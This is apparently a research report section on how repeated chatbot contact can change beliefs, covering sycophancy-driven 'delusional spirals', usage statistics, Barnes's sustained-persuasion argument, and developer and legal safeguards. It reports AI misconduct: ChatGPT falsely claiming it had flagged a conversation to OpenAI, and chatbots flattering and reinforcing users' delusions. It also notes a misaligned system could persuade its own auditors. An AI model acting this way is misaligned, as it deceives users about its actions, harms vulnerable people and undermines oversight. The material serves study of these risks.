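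A simpler explanation for the mismatch is that the two figures come from different experiments. The 40 percent figure comes from conversations with GPT-4o, and the 14 percent figure comes from later models talking to different people. Perhaps the effects of the later conversations faded at a different rate. Surveying the same people after one month, three months and ten months would settle this.

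Some effects don't appear to fade over a short period. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short discussions with a chatbot made people judge moral violations more strictly or more leniently, depending on which way the chatbot argued. Two weeks later, the effect sizes had grown. Taken literally, that would mean an *r* greater than 1, so repeated conversations would increase the effect forever, which is impossible on a scale with a maximum. The growth might be noise, or people might have kept thinking about the dilemmas before settling on a view. An effect size can also grow because people's answers become less spread out, even if the average doesn't change. In all of these cases, a constant *r* describes the result poorly.

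### Why later conversations would probably add less

The model's other assumption, that every conversation adds the same amount, is harder to defend because it soon produces impossible results. If 40 percent of an effect survives a month, about 97 percent survives a day. If a system talked to Ruth every day and added 12.9 pp each time, the total effect would approach about 430 pp on a 100-point scale.

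The end of the scale matters well before that. If Ruth starts at 40, she can rise by at most 60 points, and the first conversation covers 21.5 percent of that distance. If each later conversation also covers 21.5 percent of the remaining distance, the limit falls from 21.5 to 18.8 pp with the lower retention, and from about 72 to 36 pp with the higher one. This change halves the higher estimate, but moving Ruth from 40 to 76 would still be a very large effect.

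The system would also run short of new things to tell her. The AI systems in the UK experiments made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and in a second conversation about the same bypass, the system would have to repeat some of them or use weaker ones. That matters because facts accounted for most of the persuasion in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, and repetition alone adds little after the second exposure.

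People also seem to settle on a position within a single long conversation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked when people and an AI model changed the strength or direction of their stance as they argued. Changes became rarer as the conversation continued, and after about 20 turns both sides mostly kept their positions. An extra hour of argument in one evening would therefore probably achieve less than the first ten minutes. A month's break might give the system another chance to persuade Ruth, especially if something had happened in the meantime to make her reconsider.

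The 12.9 pp figure is also an average across people who differ in how easily they are persuaded. The easiest to persuade may move a long way in the first conversation, leaving mostly people with firmer views or stronger reasons for them. If the slow-fading part of the effect comes from people who have changed their minds for good, later conversations can't convert them again. The totals would then level off sooner than the formula predicts.

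Later conversations could be more persuasive than the first. People in *Tailored to you* said they were more willing to take advice as the week went on, though the increase was small. A system with memory could avoid arguments that had already failed, and it could use new evidence, such as a traffic survey the council had published since the last conversation. But these advantages would have to outweigh the shortage of new arguments for each conversation to shift views more than the last.

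*e* and *r* may also change when other people try to influence the same person. In the American campaign experiments, canvassing that had worked in the summer stopped working close to the election. Ruth's monthly conversations could work well while nobody else is talking about the bypass, then have almost no effect once opponents start knocking on her door.

A trial could measure these quantities instead of assuming them. Researchers would randomly assign people to have one, four or twelve conversations with an AI about the same policy, with a control group that talks to it about something else. Every schedule would end in the same week, so that the follow-up surveys came equally long after each person's last conversation. Asking for people's views just before and just after each conversation would show how much it changed them and how much of the previous change had faded. If half of the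 participants used a system that kept no information about them between conversations, researchers could also separate the effect of more conversations from the effect of the system having more information about the person.

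## Delusion and dependence in long chatbot use

The people in the four-week trials talked to an AI system for only a few hours in total. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours in 21 days. During those weeks he came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam.

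Episodes like this, which journalists call "AI psychosis", are the most dramatic evidence that long contact with a chatbot can change someone's beliefs. They are hard to interpret because the people involved chose how long to talk, and researchers usually hear about a case only after something has gone wrong.

### Two cases

Brooks had used ChatGPT as a "resource tool" for more than two years before this, according to his lawsuit against OpenAI, as described by Fortune (2025). Futurism reports that he asked it for financial advice and for recipes using food he had at home. He also went through a divorce and closed his recruiting business. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, says he had no history of mental illness.

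According to a 2025 summary of the same investigation, after Brooks had the formula he kept asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. In his complaint, Brooks says that ChatGPT urged him to warn computer security experts and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, and he did. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later went through the transcript. He found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI, Nolan (2025) reports in Fortune's Chinese edition.

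Nobody answered the warnings, and Brooks began to have doubts. He took ChatGPT's claims to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which eventually told him they were impossible (Michigan Public, 2026). When he confronted ChatGPT, it replied that none of it was real.

The complaint gives memory a large role. Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI* quotes its claim that ChatGPT used memories stored from earlier conversations to ask follow-up questions that kept Brooks engaged. The complaint also notes that OpenAI had acknowledged making ChatGPT "noticeably more sycophantic" with an update that spring. These are allegations in a continuing lawsuit, which the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists among several that the court is coordinating. Even if they are all true, the case can't show whether memory, flattery or time spent chatting mattered most. Brooks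 averaged about 14 hours a day, and Owen would need nearly two years of weekly dinners with Ruth to match his total hours.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) summarise press reports about Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, Torres believed that he was living in a false universe and that he had to unplug his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more of a drug he was already using and cut ties with his family.

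Chinese prison staff had to withhold letters to separate prisoners from people who might contradict them, whereas Torres cut himself off from such people. Both men also came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but kept using them.

### How agreement can strengthen a belief

Suppose Ruth half suspects that someone bribed the council to choose the bypass route. She mentions this to a chatbot, which tells her that she is asking the right questions and that one councillor has a brother in construction. The next evening she returns with a stronger version, in which the brother's firm will get the contract. The chatbot agrees and suggests how the money might have changed hands. After a few weeks of this, she could be certain of the bribe even though neither she nor the chatbot has found any evidence of it.

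This sycophancy happens partly because developers train models on people's ratings of replies, and people often give higher ratings to replies they agree with.

Chandra and colleagues used a simulation to test whether this loop could mislead even a perfectly rational user. At the start, the user gives a false claim a 50 percent chance of being true. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

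1. The user states an opinion. The more she believes the false claim, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot gets two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. It reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief using the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

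Each report for the false claim multiplies its odds by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), and each report against it divides them by 1.5. If the reports for the claim ever outnumber those against it by 12, the odds reach about 130 to 1 and the user is more than 99 percent sure that the claim is true.

This almost never happened in 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but it happened to half of the simulated users when the chatbot was sycophantic in every reply. Sycophancy in only a tenth of replies raised the rate detectably. Chandra and colleagues also tried restricting the chatbot to true evidence and warning the user that it might be sycophantic. Both helped, but neither solved the problem, because a chatbot can mislead someone with true facts by choosing which ones to mention.

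The half of users who didn't come to believe the false claim became sure of the truth, for equally bad reasons. The fully sycophantic chatbot wasn't promoting either belief, so the outcome depended on which opinion the user happened to voice early on. Plain agreement is therefore a poor tool for a persuader. If Owen gave Ruth, who opposes the bypass, a chatbot that agreed with everything she said about it, she would oppose it more firmly.

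To steer her towards supporting the road, the chatbot would have to disagree with her, or agree selectively, responding enthusiastically to her complaints about traffic and tepidly to her worries about the wood. Nobody seems to have wanted Brooks to believe in a levitation beam or Torres to believe in a false universe. ChatGPT did add to Brooks's ideas and urge him to act on them, so his beliefs didn't come from him alone. But these cases are evidence that a chatbot can draw a person deeper into beliefs the two of them arrived at by chance, which is different from leading someone to a belief chosen in advance.

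The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot. Real users can check with other people, and Brooks's episode ended after he consulted another source.

### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers used a language model to classify the 391,562 messages, about 20,600 per person. On a sample that people also checked, the model agreed with the majority human judgement 78 percent of the time.

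Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of theirs, and implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long as they did otherwise. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may just talk for longer.

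Some users invented rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next and to check that it was still the same one. One user kept pasting the same text into new conversations to restore the chatbot's personality. Switching off a chatbot's memory might therefore do little to help the people who most want it to remember them.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a second analysis of the 19 users, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to work out who was influencing whom. They found that chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 percent of their messages, nearly twice the rate for users. A chatbot's earlier messages also helped to predict a delusional message from the user, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages, as we would expect if the chatbots were reinforcing the delusions as well as echoing them.

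The strongest link, though, was between the chatbot's earlier messages and its own later ones. On average, the earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, and raised the odds that the user's would by about half. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so once it has called a formula a breakthrough, it tends to keep doing so. This fits the end of Brooks's episode, since Gemini had no earlier praise of its own to stay consistent with.

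A chatbot's messages may predict a user's later messages without having influenced them. If Ruth has a sleepless night and talks about nothing but the bribe the next day, her messages and the chatbot's will both become more extreme, and the chatbot's will sometimes come first. Mehta and colleagues also estimate that a single chatbot message loses half of its influence on the user by the user's next message. The effect built up only because contact was almost continuous, so the next delusional message usually arrived before the last had worn off. The messages can't show how quickly the beliefs themselves would fade if contact stopped.

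### How common these episodes are

The best-known count comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that had documented almost 300 cases when Chandra and colleagues wrote. Nobody knows how many more people would have reported a similar experience if they had heard of the group, so the count can't be turned into a rate. Two AI companies have published rates.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy). In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom work at Claude's maker, Anthropic, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", where a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs about reality,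 or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values.

| Source | What it counts | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Users active in a given week |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Users active in a given week |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion | 0.076% | Conversations |
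| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | Conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | Conversations |

Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.07 percent of that is about 560,000 people. But this count doesn't show whether ChatGPT is a cause, because any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis, whatever software they use.

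The estimate may also be badly off, because when a condition is rare, many of the cases a detector flags can be false. Suppose that 2,000 of 10 million users have these symptoms. A detector that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.05 percent of everybody else would flag 1,600 real cases and about 5,000 false ones. It would flag 0.066 percent of users, close to OpenAI's figure, but about three-quarters of those flagged would not have the symptoms. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives and warns that its estimates may change materially.

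The Claude figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's because they are shares of conversations, while OpenAI's are shares of weekly users. Someone with 200 conversations in a week counts once in OpenAI's figures but could count 200 times in the Claude figures. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. However, a user who sounds convinced at the end of a conversation may have been just as convinced at the start.

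The potential for disempowerment also differs greatly between topics, which an average over all conversations does not show. Software development made up about 40 percent of use, and fewer than 1 percent of those conversations had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 percent did.

Sycophantic agreement was by far the most common mechanism in the conversations that could distort beliefs, and outright invention was rare. Users asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and most of the patterns the researchers identified escalated during the conversation. This supports the reinforcement account with a far broader sample than one of 19 people who had come to harm.

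Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that year, but they couldn't determine why. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so training a model on such ratings could make the problem worse.

### Experiments on sycophancy

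Trying to make people delusional would be unethical, so researchers can instead test the effects of an agreeable chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had 800 people talk to one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that treated the user's actions as justified and one that treated them as unjustified. According to a summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), affirmation encouraged people to justify themselves, made them less willing to repair their relationships, and raised their trust in the AI. The comparison exaggerates the effect of agreement alone, because the other version told people they were in the wrong.

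Ibrahim and colleagues also used a neutral version, and in their three-week trial agreement had little effect on what people thought. Compared with participants who had the neutral version, those with the sycophantic one were no more certain of their views, were no less intellectually humble, and didn't rate themselves more highly relative to the average person. If agreement steadily inflated people's beliefs, some of these measures should have changed.

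The trial had only about 340 people in each group, though, so it would probably have missed any harm that affects one person in 1,000. Participants also talked to the chatbot only every other day, about everyday dilemmas. A chatbot's agreement can mislead people much more when the subject is a supposed mathematical discovery that nobody else has checked.

Sycophancy may weaken the checks on a belief more than it directly strengthens the belief. In another of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had just talked to the sycophantic version felt less need to discuss the problem further (*d* = 0.26). They also expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (*d* = 0.18). These are small effects from one conversation, but they reduce the chance that someone else will hear the idea and object. Many people also prefer the sycophantic version. When 500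 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 55 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

### Dependence

Some users change what they do without adopting any strange belief. In the most severe cases of reliance that Sharma and colleagues describe, people consulted Claude before doing almost anything, even to decide whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching message limits. Others had it write their messages to partners and relatives word for word. Some sent those messages and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

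Here too, the users mostly asked for what they got. They usually came back for help with one decision after another, without the conversation escalating. But someone who asks a chatbot what to do 40 times in one conversation gives it 40 chances to influence them, whether or not anyone uses them.

### Vulnerable users or influential chatbots

The main rival explanation is that people who are already becoming ill, lonely or obsessed use chatbots more. Radio and television have long featured in people's delusions without necessarily causing them. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. On this view, Torres would have had a breakdown anyway, and the chatbot only supplied the content of his delusions. Long hours of use could also be a symptom, since a person in a manic state may hardly sleep and so have more time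 to fill.

The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues gives this explanation some support. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* reports that the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect, while people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. We would expect this pattern if loneliness leads to heavy use, but the trial can't rule out that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use.

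Brooks's case, by contrast, is weak evidence that his belief depended on ChatGPT rather than on an illness. He had used ChatGPT for two years without trouble. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't yield to contrary evidence, but his belief collapsed within about three weeks, after another chatbot contradicted it. However, his divorce and the end of his business may have made him easier to influence, and the claim that he had no earlier illness rests largely on his own account.

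Both explanations can be true of the same person. Fortune (2025) reports on a lawsuit over the killing of a Connecticut woman by her son, which alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. In the Claude data, signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted against their values were more common when the user seemed vulnerable. Vulnerable people may be easier to influence, or the same distress may have made them seem vulnerable and led them to the belief.

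A developer could separate these explanations by giving a less sycophantic model to a random half of its users a few months before the rest. This would randomise an improvement rather than a harm. If vulnerable people were going to become delusional anyway, both groups would have the same rate of new cases. If the chatbot's agreement contributes, the group with the new model would have a lower rate, and the difference would show how much.

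Such a trial would have to be very large. If 0.07 percent of people normally developed symptoms during the trial, researchers would need about half a million people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 0.056 percent. They would have to measure symptoms outside the chatbot, through surveys or health records, because a less agreeable chatbot might change what people type without changing what they believe. They would also need to track anyone who switched to a more flattering chatbot.

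OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent. The update would have been a good opportunity to study whether fewer users become ill when a chatbot's replies improve, but the company reports only how the replies changed.

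## The argument from sustained access to AI risk

Nobody seems to have chosen the beliefs that Brooks and Torres ended up with. The argument that persuasive AI threatens whole societies is about what could happen if someone did choose, and had that kind of contact with millions of people at once. Barnes made most of this argument in 2021, relying heavily on Shulman's ideas. She didn't number her premises, but the argument needs five:

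1. Large, lasting changes in what people believe usually take long personal contact.
2. Human persuaders can give that much contact to only a few people.
3. AI systems remove this limit, and people willingly spend the hours with them.
4. Contact with an AI system contains whatever makes long human contact persuasive.
5. A developer, a company using its models, a state, or a misaligned AI system (one with goals its developers didn't intend) could direct that contact towards a chosen belief.

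Barnes worried more about ideologies than about any single false belief. Movements that work hard to spread currently lose many converts and pass their doctrine on imperfectly to the next generation. If AI systems fixed both problems, she thought, authoritarian governments could become very stable, or societies could split into groups that no longer cooperate.

She put the danger at perhaps a tenth of that from more standard scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. She also gave her companion and her assistant each a 30 percent chance of being possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She called these numbers "very made-up".

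### Time or trust

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. They compare a claim with what they already believe and consider whether its source is competent and shares their interests. If they have no good reason to accept the claim, they tend to reject it. Barnes accepts a similar view on the evolutionary grounds that our ancestors would have been seriously harmed by letting strangers change their minds.

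This supports the first premise for strangers, but it also suggests that hours of contact are only a proxy for trust. On Mercier's account, Ruth listens to her husband about the bypass because he is usually right about local matters and would have to live with the noise too. Another thousand hours with a man who was usually wrong, or who owned land along the route, would make her trust him less.

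The best reply is that a good record takes time to build. If Barnes's assistant had been right for a year about train times, tax forms and Ruth's dog's medicine, Ruth would have good reason to believe it about the flood risk from the new road. Her vigilance would then help anyone who used the assistant to mislead her. Romance fraudsters build trust more crudely, by letting a victim withdraw a little money from a fake investment.

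The brief conversations in deep canvassing and the conspiracy experiments are clear exceptions to the premise, because they produced changes that lasted for months without any relationship. But a view about one policy or one theory is a small part of someone's life, and no doorstep conversation has been shown to make people give up a career, as the Unification Church's workshops did with a few guests. If brief contact could do that, the risk would be greater, because a persuader wouldn't need to hold anyone's attention for long.

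### The supply of human persuaders

Suppose a government wanted to give each of a million people the 156 hours that Owen gives Ruth in a year of weekly dinners. It would need about 87,000 persuaders working 1,800 hours a year. At £15 an hour, they would cost £2.3 billion.

A large state could afford that. Barnes guesses that governments already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on propaganda, although she found no reliable estimate. Other organisations have obtained contact time without paying market wages. The Chinese prisons used cellmates, churches use their members' friendships, and scam syndicates use forced labour. So a shortage of hours can't be the only limit.

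Finding good persuaders is harder than finding enough hours. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their professional canvassers £140 an hour, and the AI systems were still more persuasive. At that rate, the government's bill would rise to about £22 billion. If an AI system cost 10p an hour to run, the same amount of contact would cost about £16 million.

Any of the 87,000 people could also refuse to cooperate by softening the message, lying about their results or showing the script to a journalist. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues more broadly that political leaders are limited by their need for other people's cooperation, but that AI systems loyal to one person could replace many of those people. It lists propaganda, censorship and surveillance among the government work that such systems could take over.

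This makes the second premise plausible for persuasion that most people would object to carrying out. The premise is less convincing for causes with plenty of volunteers. A popular church or party already has thousands of members who will talk to their neighbours without pay.

### How many hours people spend with AI

The trials of repeated contact paid their participants, so they can't show how much time people would give an AI system without being paid. One trial suggests it may not be much. Fang and colleagues asked people to use a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and average use was only a little over five minutes a day.

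Most use of general chatbots looks too light to support this argument. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by economists and OpenAI staff, reports that about 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If a message and its reply take a minute, the average user would spend about 22 hours a year with ChatGPT, a seventh of the time Ruth spends at Owen's dinners. Only about 2 percent of the messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

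People spend much longer with companion apps. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated in 2024 that the average user of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, spent 93 minutes a day on it. That would be 566 hours over a year. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion, but only 13 percent used one every day.

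| | Time per week | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average ChatGPT user, mid-2025, at a minute per message | 26 minutes | 22 hours |
| Owen's dinners with Ruth | 3 hours | 156 hours |
| Average Character.AI user, 2024 | 11 hours | 566 hours |
| Allan Brooks during his episode | 100 hours | Lasted three weeks |

These figures are at least a year old, and an average can hide a small group of very heavy users. If 1 percent of 800 million people talked to a chatbot as much as the average Character.AI user did, that would be 8 million people. They wouldn't be a cross-section of the population, so the argument is stronger for young people and people who seek out companionship than for voters in general.

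Persuasion would also take up only part of the time a person spends with an AI. Ruth might happily spend 93 minutes a day talking to a character from a detective novel, but leave if he kept bringing up the bypass. A persuader would have to limit how often the subject came up, as a friend does, and might get only a few minutes a week on it.

Barnes expected companies to face this trade-off because they would offer free companions and charge marketers to have them promote products. She mentions claims that Xiaoice, a companion chatbot created by Microsoft, sold products in Japan far more effectively than coupons or advertising campaigns. The claims are hard to evaluate because people who talk to a companion may already be more likely to buy.

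Companies can also make it harder for people to stop using a chatbot. According to Barnes, the companion company Replika misled users about its chatbot's ability to grow and learn, and guilt-tripped them to keep them talking. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that people can want an AI system more while enjoying it less, so someone who keeps coming back may not be choosing freely in the sense the third premise requires.

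### Substitutes for control of surroundings

The fourth premise is weakest when it comes to control of the target's surroundings. Captors had nearly total control in the cases that looked most like forced conversion, while a chatbot has very little.

Ruth can close the app, ask another chatbot, as Brooks did, or walk next door. Most converts to the Unification Church left within two years even though they could lose their home and friends by leaving, and someone who deletes an app loses much less.

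According to the five-level persuasion scale's author, people often give in because of what someone can offer or withhold. An employer can pay them, and their mother will be sad the next time they see her if she doesn't get flowers on Mother's Day. But a user can shut the laptop on a chatbot that berates them. The same author doubts that tailoring messages to individuals would work much better than sorting people into about 100 types. If that is right, a system that spent a year getting to know one person might gain little persuasive power from it.

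Defenders of the argument can reply that a persuader doesn't need to stop people from leaving if they are reluctant to leave, and dependence can make them reluctant. If Ruth's assistant held ten years of her plans, letters and health notes, switching to a rival would mean explaining her life again. If it were a companion chatbot, she might also feel guilty about leaving. Barnes reports that some Replika users told others to shut the app when they weren't using it, because their Replika had said it suffered when left alone. For people who believe this, the chatbot has something like the mother's power to make them feel bad.

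A trusted adviser can also influence someone without silencing anyone else. If Ruth always asks her assistant first, and its answer satisfies her, she may never look for another opinion. Barnes's test for "highly competent" persuasion involves this situation.

Filtering comes closest to the control that Lifton described. Suppose Ruth lets the assistant summarise the local news, and it leaves out an engineer's report that the bypass would flood the wood. She can't object to the omission, because she doesn't know about the report. She could read the newspaper herself, but people use summaries to avoid doing that.

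None of these fully replaces control, and how well they work depends on the subject. The whole town is arguing about the bypass, so Owen or somebody else will probably mention the report to Ruth. A filter would work much better on a question that nobody she knows discusses, such as which pension fund to choose or what is happening in a distant war. The same filter could protect her if it were honest. Barnes hoped that people would adopt truthful assistants before persuasive ones became powerful, because an assistant could then warn its user about manipulation by other systems.

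No experiment has yet measured how much dependence, adviser status or filtering adds to the influence of conversation. They are reasons to think that a chatbot could partly make up for its lack of control, but they are not evidence that any chatbot has done so.

### Directing the influence

The delusion cases only weakly support the fifth premise, because the chatbots mostly reinforced ideas that came up in conversation. A persuader with a goal would have to train or instruct a system to move people towards one belief over many months, which could be difficult.

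Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI system, with participants paid $20 an hour. A developer could ask each person for their opinion afterwards and train the system to change opinions more. But the same money would pay for only about 32,000 relationships that lasted as long as Owen and Ruth's year of dinners, and the developer would have to wait a year for the results. What people say straight after a conversation is also a poor guide to what they will believe months later, as the follow-up surveys showed.

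A company with a popular AI product can avoid much of this problem. People use the product without being paid, and the company can give them different versions and compare their opinions a year later. This would require deliberate effort and access to private conversations, but not a new kind of AI.

Secrecy would be harder, because a chatbot that promoted the bypass to a million people would leave a million written records, and any journalist could ask it about the road. But personalisation would make the persuasion somewhat harder to detect. Ruth might hear about ambulances while her neighbour heard about house prices, and neither conversation would look like part of a campaign.

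States have already intervened in what chatbots say about politics. In 2017, Chinese companies took down and then modified two chatbots, BabyQ and Microsoft's XiaoBing, after the chatbots criticised the Communist Party. This shows that a state can control the political views a chatbot expresses. It doesn't show that a state can use a chatbot to persuade people, which is much harder than stopping it from criticising the government.

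Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people whose job is to check it. It wouldn't need access to millions of people. Those checking it may spend more time with AI than any companion user does, since a full-time auditor could work with one for 1,800 hours a year. But they are also trained to be suspicious, keep records of what the system tells them and work with colleagues who can disagree. As Barnes points out, a system that could plan strategically would also have other ways to gain power, so persuasion would be only part of the problem.

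### Kokotajlo's alternative

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, liked Barnes's argument but thought it focused too much on exotic possibilities. In his reply, he described a more mundane scenario that he considered really dangerous, in which nobody has an AI companion.

In this scenario, Kokotajlo imagined that by 2026 AI would cut the cost of censorship by a factor of 100, so one censor with AI assistants could do a job that used to take hundreds or thousands of people. Journalists, speechwriters and the companies that run recommendation algorithms would also use AI to make political content twice as effective. As an illustration, he supposed that media in 2020 moved people 2 percentile points along the ideological spectrum for every hour a week they spent on it. Someone who watched five hours a week would have moved 10 points in 2020 and would move 20 with the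 new tools.

His scenario requires only that propaganda and censorship already have some effect, and that AI makes them cheaper or better for some groups than for others. The ideologies with the best tools would then grow at the expense of the rest, even without long personal contact or people who are attached to a chatbot.

The propaganda half is doubtful. The figure of 2 points per hour was an example rather than a measurement, and experiments on campaign adverts and leaflets usually find far smaller effects. Doubling an effect of a tenth of a point would change very little. People also choose political media they already agree with, so selection could explain much of the apparent effect of watching it.

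Censorship is a stronger mechanism, because a censor doesn't have to win an argument. If the council could delete every post about flooding in the wood, Ruth would hear fewer objections to the bypass, and so would everyone she might ask. A state that censors can therefore exert some control over people's surroundings without talking to any of them. Censorship also removes the rival sources that make AI companions less dangerous. In a country where no one can censor the news, the censorship half of the scenario mostly doesn't apply.

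Kokotajlo asked for research on how the cost of censorship and the effect of propaganda have changed over time. Without that research, it is hard to judge whether his prediction for 2026 came true. In an earlier essay, he expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, and gave a 5 percent chance that the problem would be more important than AI alignment.

### What developers test

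OpenAI originally made persuasion one of four risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tracks in its models. The other three were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". The company now addresses persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and through limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. It also investigates misuse, including influence operations.

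A year of gradual influence isn't instantaneous, so it meets the requirement that a risk be instantaneous or irremediable only if its effects are irremediable. The evidence that persuasion fades suggests that they usually aren't, at least if the contact stops. But a reversible harm can still continue for years because nobody notices it.

Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or as a matter for its existing usage rules. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category, which is where OpenAI puts risks it studies but doesn't yet track.

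The framework may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards, neither of which is specific to persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which classified the model on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

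Google went in the opposite direction and added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The latest version found for this report, Google's April *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. Under this threshold, the change may happen "over the course of interactions with the model", which could include months of contact.

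The published test in Google DeepMind (2026) measures attitudes only before and after a single intervention, so a model could pass it easily and still be persuasive over six months. Google DeepMind's five-day study of chatbot advice covered repeated contact, but the chatbot wasn't trying to change anyone's beliefs.

If a model reached the threshold, Google would have to develop safeguards and a documented case for the model's safety before releasing it to the public. But Google calls the threshold exploratory and says research on this risk is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate protection against model theft, partly because manipulation does harm slowly and society may be able to defend itself.

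The threshold also belongs to the section on misuse, which covers people who use a model to do harm. A separate section covers misaligned models, and its thresholds concern stealth and AI research rather than manipulation. Google thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by its own staff, so the framework barely addresses a developer that decides to influence its users. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework more generally for relying on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

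### What the law limits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is aimed at people who direct AI systems to manipulate others. It bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour, if this appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision and is likely to cause significant harm. A system can break this rule through its effects, even if nobody intended them. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

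The Act's preamble says that the harm may build up over time, so the ban can apply to a long relationship as well as to a single message. But the ban doesn't require anyone to test for such harm. It would also be hard to apply if an assistant gave Ruth true but selective facts until she supported the bypass, since she might never make a decision that caused significant harm.

China has gone furthest in regulating relationships between people and AI. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules that would require providers of human-like AI services to watch for emotional dependence and intervene, let users leave easily, and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable human-like custom agents before the final rules took effect on 15 July.

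The American laws mainly require disclosure and protection from self-harm. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they aren't talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice when a reasonable person might be misled. For users the company knows are minors, it also requires a reminder to take a break every three hours. Both laws require a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking.

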